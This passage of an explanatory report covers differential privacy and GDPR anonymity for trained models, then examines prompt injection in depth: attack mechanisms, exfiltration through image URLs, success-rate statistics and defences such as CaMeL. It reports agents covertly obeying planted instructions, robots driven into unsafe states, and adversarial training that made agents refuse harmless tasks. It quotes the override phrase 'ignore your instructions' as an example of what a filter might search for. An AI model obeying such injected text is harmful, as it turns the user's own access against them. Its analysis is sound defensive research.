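The attacks so far show what particular methods can recover. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that limits what any method can learn about a single record, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A training procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

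P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including the record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to declare "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of that verdict is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these gives

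true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means wrongly accusing 10 out of 10,000 people who were not in the data. Ignoring δ, the guarantee allows the following:

| ε | e^ε | Most members the attack can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 2, the attacker would correctly identify at most 74 out of 10,000 members. At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing, and applying the definition to the opposite verdict only lowers the limit to 99.97%. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore says very little about how well its training data is protected. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist real attacks quite well, because the guarantee describes the worst case, but its developer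 would have to show this by testing.

Developers usually train such a model by changing each training step in two ways. The program first scales down any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no example has an outsized influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. The noise obscures what any one example contributed, but the model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of examples. Accuracy drops most on rare facts, because the model sees few examples of them.

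### What the guarantee costs

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, is the best public test of the trade-offs of differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports that the model was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning would leave anything memorised in pre-training unprotected. Each training step combined about 518,000 examples because larger batches reduce the relative effect of the noise that differential privacy adds.

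VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When given the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount of their training data.

The privacy came at a high price in ability, as a comparison with a newer Gemma model and OpenAI's much older GPT-2 shows:

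| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues consider the model about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy method accounts for only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also had a more recent design and training recipe. The large loss on general knowledge is to be expected from a method that limits how much a model can learn from a few documents.

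The guarantee also applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For someone whose details appear in two sequences, the exponent doubles from 2 to 4, and the limit on detection rises from 0.74% to 5.5%. With four sequences, the exponent reaches 8 and there is no useful limit. People who are mentioned often online therefore get little formal protection.

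In medicine, lost accuracy can injure patients. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin formula and tested them in simulated clinical trials. With ε of 1 or less, their attack could no longer predict the genes accurately. But for ε up to 5, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times that of current practice, which gives everyone the same starting dose. Above 5, the formula was clinically useful but no longer protected the genes. Later methods may do better, but part of the conflict is hard to avoid. Differential privacy is meant to hide the effect of one patient's record, but this attack mostly exploited the general link between gene and dose, and enough noise to hide that link also makes the doses less accurate.

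### Output limits, deduplication and unlearning

Most providers will look for a cheaper defence, such as revealing less in each answer. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded their face recognition model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the query-based attack no longer produced a recognisable face. With rounding to 0.1, it produced no image at all. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt, and *Unstoppable Attack* has since presented an inversion method that uses only the label, without confidence scores. Query limits and refusals also help. GPT-4.1's refusals, for example, prevented the extraction of most of the Harry Potter novel. None of these defences helps against an attacker who has the model's weights.

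Deduplication removes extra copies of passages from the training data. Models memorise repeated passages more readily, so this reduces what they store, with little loss of ability. A developer should already be doing it as a partial defence against poisoning. It doesn't protect a rare passage that the model memorises from a single copy, and it may miss a person whose details appear in many different texts.

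Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records after training, for example when a patient withdraws consent. Retraining without the record does this reliably but can take as much computation as the original training. Other methods need less computation because they adjust the finished weights, but the developer then has to show that the record's influence is gone. Failed attempts to extract the record are weak evidence of this. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues stress, a model may have memorised text that a given extraction method fails to recover, and fine-tuning can make a model produce text it had seemed unable to produce.

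### When a model counts as anonymous

These results matter legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, its owner can store, sell or publish it without considering the people in the training data. If it isn't, the model itself falls under the GDPR, and the owner needs a legal basis for using it.

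The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. The Board reasons that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model contains no record that anyone could look up. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, which decide individual cases and must take the opinion into account.

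For other models, the Board requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model be insignificant, and likewise the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that only a hospital's employees can use may therefore need less testing to meet these requirements than one that anybody can download.

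Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", which makes the test stricter than the measures used in most of the research. An AUC of 0.55 averages an attack's success over many records, so a few unusual records could still be easy to identify. Query limits and output filters help only with the second condition, because someone with direct access to the model can bypass them.

The Board gives no figure for "insignificant". It lists differential privacy among the measures that authorities should look for, but does not name an acceptable ε and says that no measure on its list is conclusive. A provider could use the bound above to support its case, at least if ε is small and covers everything the data contains about a person. Tests against known attacks such as membership inference and model inversion also count, but only as evidence of resistance to those attacks. The provider also has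 to document all this. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may find that the provider has breached the GDPR's accountability duty.

A large language model trained on the open web would have trouble meeting this standard, because researchers have extracted training data from such models. It is less clear how the standard applies to attacks that take thousands of automated attempts. These attacks require little effort but are far from normal use, and the opinion leaves that judgment to the authorities.

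The law behind the opinion may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces the plans to a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR and the AI Act. The changes to the definition of personal data were important for AI because a narrower definition could take more models outside the GDPR. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they want to keep the existing definition. They would add wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes, which The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes as a clarification. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament at that point, so the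 current definition and the Board's test for anonymity remained in force.

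## Prompt injection: how it works and how often it succeeds

In prompt injection, the attacker only has to get text into a finished model's input, whereas data poisoning and model inversion both depend on the training data.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. Before the model does anything, the software around it builds one long text. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, this text usually contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools that the model may call, and the output of each tool call. The emails arrive as tool output. The software converts everything to tokens, and the model calculates

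p(next token | s, u, r)

where s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the employee's request and r for the retrieved emails. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The separate letters are only a convenience for the reader. The model receives a single sequence, in which a token from a stranger's email can affect the answer just as a token from the developer can. An agent goes through this cycle again after every tool call, so an instruction that it picked up in the third step is usually still in the sequence at the thirtieth.

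Models usually follow the right part of their input, because markers separate the parts and developers train models to rank the developer's text above the user's and both above text from third parties. OpenAI researchers proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in April 2024. The ranking is a learned tendency, so an attacker can look for wording on which it fails. A rule against following any instructions in a document would also block legitimate requests, such as filling in a form according to the notes on its second page or installing a program according to its manual. The model therefore has to decide which of a document's instructions belong to the task, and an attacker may have written the document.

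*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless example of prompt injection. The experimenters gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for complete worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. Because the hidden text looked like part of the assignment, a filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" might well have missed it.

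Attackers hide text from people in many ways, including white letters on a white background, comments in a web page's code and zero-width characters. The security team at Brave, a browser maker, passed instructions to an agent through a screenshot. Attackers may not need words. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark for web agents, in which researchers used a method close to model evasion. They changed only a product's picture, and the rate at which the agent selected that product rose from 10% to 76.67%.

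### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". It became widely known in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted an example in which a line in the input overrode a translation prompt. A day later, the independent researcher Simon Willison published an analysis and proposed the name "prompt injection". These early cases were direct injection, in which the attacker typed to the model. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors described indirect injection, in which the victim is a user who may have asked only for a summary.

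Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It targets the model's safety training, whereas Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on language models. A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to print its confidential system prompt has used direct injection, and one who gets a recipe for poison from it has jailbroken it. A seller who gets the chatbot to recommend a product to everyone by hiding a line in the product's description has used indirect injection. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap because the same wording can defeat both the developer's instructions and the safety training. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish because the user is honest and the attacker uses that user's access.

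Text that a user pastes into a chat is a borderline case, because the user submits it but somebody else may have written it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's public report on how it tested the model, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model resists malicious instructions less well than before when they are in text that users paste in. This may be because pasted text arrives in the user's part of the input, which the model has learned to trust more than a web page.

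### What turns an odd reply into a breach

In June 2025 Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Companies can easily overlook the third condition, because a system without an email tool can still meet it if its chat window loads pictures from the web, as many do. As Rijo explains, the model's answer can include a picture whose web address contains the stolen data, and the chat window sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the picture.

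Willison's conditions cover data theft, but prompt injection can also do damage without sending any data out. It can cause an agent to delete files or make payments, or a recruiter's model to give a manipulated CV too high a score.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, met all three conditions. Copilot had access to private data by design because it works with a company's own emails and documents. Anyone could supply untrusted content by sending an email, and a single crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking on anything. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The listing establishes that an attack was possible but is not evidence that criminals carried one out.

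An assistant's access also makes ordinary software flaws more serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found a way for any browser extension to take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email and calendar. The attack didn't require fooling the model with hidden text, and a conventional check on the click would stop it.

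Users may never find out that a prompt injection has succeeded. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines "covert" successes, in which an agent carries out the attacker's instruction and leaves no trace of it in its reply. It found that covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. An attack designed to make the agent return produced more covert successes than the alternatives across the four models tested, and it needed only a single tool result. The experiments covered single requests, and a user might notice something in a longer conversation.

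### One attempt and many attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. As calculated earlier, a 1% chance per independent attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real results rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model from the security firm Gray Swan, which can be set against what independent attempts would produce:

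| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The gap arises largely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i, the expected share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within k attempts is

average over i of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

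Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has broken about 10% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% rate. A provider therefore needs to know which scenarios attacks succeed in, as well as how often they succeed. If the successes all involve one tool, the provider can restrict that tool.

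The rate that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's files and can send it a new email every day will eventually reach the many-attempt rate. Planting text on a public web page instead makes one attempt on each of many agents, so the expected number of successes is the number of agents times the one-attempt rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a one-attempt rate of 0.1%, a page that 100,000 agents read would compromise about 100 of them. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test of agents in working software environments, attributes the main threat of indirect injection to its persistence and scale more than to the success of any single attempt.

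### Rates in the developers' own tests

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often prompt injection succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One test, run by Gray Swan, uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked on several models. The attacks span 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface, and aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unwanted payment. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The Claude models ran without their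 special safeguards against injection, while the other models ran through their public interfaces, which may have had such safeguards.

A fixed test set measures resistance to known attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test in July. Anthropic's later report gives 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

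Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains on the test scenarios themselves against earlier Claude models. For browsers, professional testers wrote attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and a program checks whether each injection succeeds. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Environment | Scenarios and attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | With injection safeguards |
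|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40, with 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40, with 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser | 110, with 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 10 | 0%, none |

In the first row, successful attacks again cluster in certain scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly break all 40, yet the attacker never succeeded in nine of them. The second row covers the same model and scenarios, but the success rate is six times as high because the attacker trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, since real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk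 detection each time they try.

Most of the failures in coding resulted unexpectedly from a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking, which diverts suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through answers from the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. For a customer, the success rate against the whole system matters, and here the filter against hacking weakened the protection against prompt injection.

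Results in one environment are a poor guide to results in another, and which environments are most secure can change within months. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026, but attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In the Fable 5.1 tests, coding was the most vulnerable environment and computer use was nearly secure. The models differ, but better attackers probably explain much of the change in coding.

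OpenAI reports the share of attacks its models resist, not the share that succeed. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect injection was almost 300 times as likely to succeed. Scores this high have limited meaning when the test is old. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, meaning that their scores were too high to show differences between them. It therefore trained its own automated attacker.

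The companies' figures do not support a ranking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the Shade attacker on a different model, comparisons between models need caution because Shade had been trained against Claude models. The report's 85 test cases also had a narrower aim, since the attacker could plant text only where a malicious outsider could reasonably reach. An attack counted as a success if the agent achieved the attacker's goal within a single turn.

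### Rates in independent benchmarks

Benchmarks from outside the large developers mostly find higher attack success rates. *INFUSE* (October 2026) covers 40 tasks for agents that use tools. StakeBench ran 3,168 attack trials against two web agents on shopping tasks. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put coding agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 generation in control of robots and planted instructions in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device drivers. The rates below are per run, without repeated attempts on the same target.

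| Benchmark | What counted as a success | Rate for indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | A language model judged that the attack had compromised the run | 19.6% on average |
| *INFUSE* | A rule-based check found the same | 15.4% on average |
| StakeBench | The injection influenced the agent's shopping task as intended | 41.67% to 68.16% |
| *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | The robot system reached an unsafe state | 81.82% to 90.91% |

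The two INFUSE averages differ by more than four percentage points, although only the scoring method changed. A looser definition of success can change the rate much more. Rijo cites a benchmark from Meta in which simple, human-written injections succeeded "partially" in up to 86% of realistic cases, a figure that includes agents that started the attacker's task but didn't finish it.

Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer in INFUSE. The attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for its successor GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model can score well because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions, and it might fail at the user's instructions for the same reason.

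The robot experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the developers' figures, because both cover GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's test, but at least four in five succeeded when it controlled a robot. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, and agents followed planted instructions even when these conflicted with the scene in front of the robot. The sample was small, with nine or ten successes out of 11, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps training against injection focuses on web pages and office documents, and an agent that runs equipment may treat a supplier's update as a legitimate source of instructions. A provider therefore can't apply a model's published rate to its own product.

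PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests attacks during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark that has breached that model. As a security company, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but model developers also have a commercial interest in their own findings.

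Researchers have to vary one factor at a time to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October study of 14 models, does this with adaptive attacks.

### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have begun to use indirect injection, but the public evidence is much better for attempts than for successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacks on agents. These findings show that criminals have tried such attacks and expect to try them often. For a theft to succeed, an agent with access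 to money must read the hidden text, follow it and complete the payment, and neither finding establishes that this happened.

Detections of this kind can overstate or understate the threat. A web scan finds planted text whether or not it works on any current agent, so a rising count may only reflect criminals copying each other's injections in the hope that they work. But web scans miss injections in private email, and users have no reason to report the covert attacks described above.

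Low success rates may not deter criminals. Spam works with very few replies because sending it costs next to nothing, and a hidden paragraph on a web page is even cheaper because it can stay up for months and reach every agent that visits. Payments do leave evidence, however. Most cryptocurrencies record transactions publicly, so investigators who find an attacker's address in hidden text can check whether it received money, but they cannot tell from the record whether a person or a deceived agent sent it.

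## Whether prompt injection can be prevented

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The usual argument for this view is that language models read instructions and data through one channel, training only makes them less likely to obey the wrong text, and an attacker who fails can try again. This is a strong argument against relying on the model to protect itself, but it is much weaker when other software controls what the model may do.

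### Testing the argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the point about one channel into a theorem. They ask how reliably anyone could tell from a model's internal state whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of states differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "send" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

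The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the overlap persists in deeper layers, where the model combines each word with its context. A model can also mistake the source of a text without carrying out the attack, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of prevention but doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. It doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which an external program authorises tool calls.

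Separate channels would not be enough, however, because agents sometimes have to follow instructions in the documents they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, adds that untrusted data can do harm even when the agent follows no instructions in it. For example, an agent could pay money into a false account listed in an invoice.

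Training can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but it can't rule it out. Encryption also leaves an attacker some chance of success, but the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is one in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and nobody considers that a weakness. Cryptographers can tie the odds of an attack succeeding to calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, while developers of language models can only measure how often the attacks they have succeed. A better attack can raise that rate at any time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most.

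Retrying helps attackers more when they can observe more of what the agent does. In laboratory tests, an attacking program typically gets a full record of the agent's actions and uses it to rewrite the injection. Someone who emails an injection to a company's assistant sees at most a reply. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account first.

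### Training models to resist

OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to rank sources of instructions, as described in the previous section. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 40 agent tasks with a search that rewrites each injection up to 248 times and builds on the most promising versions. The search hijacked the agent in 37 of the tasks. The ranking may still stop careless attacks, but it did little against a persistent attacker.

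Adversarial training includes prompt injections in the training data. The developer typically trains a second model to write injections, keeps the ones that work, and trains the agent to complete the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

One might expect more attacks to make a better training set. In November 2026 He and colleagues reported that this is not always so. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers trained agents on each collection, and on a third from their own tool, PIPETTE. They then tried three new kinds of attack on each agent. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked:

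| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others amount to one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both agents were trained, so the result doesn't mean that training made an agent more vulnerable than no training.

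He and colleagues think that the tools kept producing similar attacks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it can collect thousands of rewordings of it. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by strategy and gives its attacking model an extra reward for a success that the known strategies don't explain. Its collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, and produced the most resistant agents. This suggests that the problem was a lack of variety, and that large collections are not harmful in themselves.

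Training can also make an agent too cautious. The Llama agent completed 40% of harmless tasks before training, but only about 16% after learning by imitation from attacks produced by either published tool. The complete PIPETTE method avoided this loss by teaching the agent to check whether each planned action served the user's request, and by rewarding or penalising individual tokens. After this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models, and repeatedly rewritten attacks hijacked at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested that way. But the rewriting program used a small model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

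Training a model to resist prompt injection protects it only partly in new situations. In *ToolHazard* (2026), training on three attack strategies reduced the success rate from 37% to 27%, close to the 25% reached by training on all six. *TRACER* (2026) tested a model trained on malicious follow-up messages. When the same attacks arrived as retrieved documents, the success rate rose from 18% to 53%. Training on several channels considerably reduced the number of successful attacks but did not eliminate them. A provider that adds a new source of text to its product therefore needs to retest the product. *SecPO* (2026) presents another training method and states that stronger attacks may defeat it.

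### Filters and their false alarms

A filter is a separate model that checks incoming text for injections, so an attacker has to fool both the filter and the main model. But injections can also target the filter, because it is a model itself. In experiments by He and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard reduced the success rate of an attack that imitated chat markers to 0.24% on Qwen3-4B, but one that imitated tool definitions still succeeded 31% of the time.

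Because real injections are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a filter catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. For every 10,000 documents, it raises about 100 false alarms and one genuine one. If the system discards everything the filter flags, it also loses information that the user needs. With PromptGuard, the agent attacked with imitation chat markers completed 16% of its tasks, compared with 32% without a filter.

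Filters also struggle with useful instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that contain such instructions. When there was no attack, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence, 10% with a filter called PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI's filter.

Stricter instructions to the model were the most effective single defence tested in *INFUSE*, though their effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models. Filters designed for chat conversations did poorly on injections planted in an agent's working environment.

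### How CaMeL limits a deceived model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some injections will fool the model. It argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results. Text in those results cannot influence the model, but such an agent can do very little.

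CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows much more. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email the total of today's invoice to Maria in accounts:

1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the invoice, writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, asks for the total, and emails the answer to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
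3. A second model reads the invoice and returns the total. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer. The interpreter stores the answer and passes it on.
4. Each piece of data carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the system's security rules.

A hidden instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger now has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that read the instruction can't send anything. The labels matter when the plan depends on untrusted text. If the employee asks the assistant to send a confidential report to the address given in an email, an attacker may have supplied that address. The label shows that the address came from the email, so the interpreter can block sending the report there.

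Text in the invoice can still cause the second model to return the wrong total, which Maria would then receive. CaMeL protects the sequence of actions and restricts where data can go, but it does not ensure that the data is correct.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of everyday agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and that no injection succeeded within the attack model it was designed for. When He and colleagues ran CaMeL with the much weaker Qwen3-4B, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, perhaps because some of the attackers' goals needed only steps already in the plan.

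### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL fails at tasks in which the agent has to work out what to do as it goes along. For example, an agent making a purchase may find that the shop first requires a code from an email, and a program written before the agent opened the page may have no step for that. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, whereas all 60 of their own tasks do. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models they tested. The effect on a real product depends on how many of its tasks require replanning. An assistant that processes invoices might be affected little, but one that browses the web freely could become almost useless.

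One solution is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes branches in advance for everything it expects, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

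The attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but may be able to choose which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering". Checking the screen against the page's code or asking a second model can help, but neither is certain to work.

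*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also labels data but lets the planning model choose one action at a time, and reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so the answer must carry the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, most data may count as both confidential and untrusted, and the rules then block nearly everything. The labels can also be wrong from the start if a user pastes in a stranger's text and the system treats it as the user's own.

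### What can be proved

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to establish what such designs guarantee. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy would not also reveal. For example, if an assistant is meant to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar doesn't count as a leak, but one that obtains a password reset code does.

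His main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. If the system withdraws them any later, an injected call can get through first. As a result, the agent can no longer answer an email after reading it if answering requires one of those tools.

The theorem holds for any wording of the injection, a guarantee that testing a trained model cannot provide. But it assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleted files, and it doesn't apply to agents that let the model choose every action, as many of today's agents do.

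### Permissions, approval and products in use

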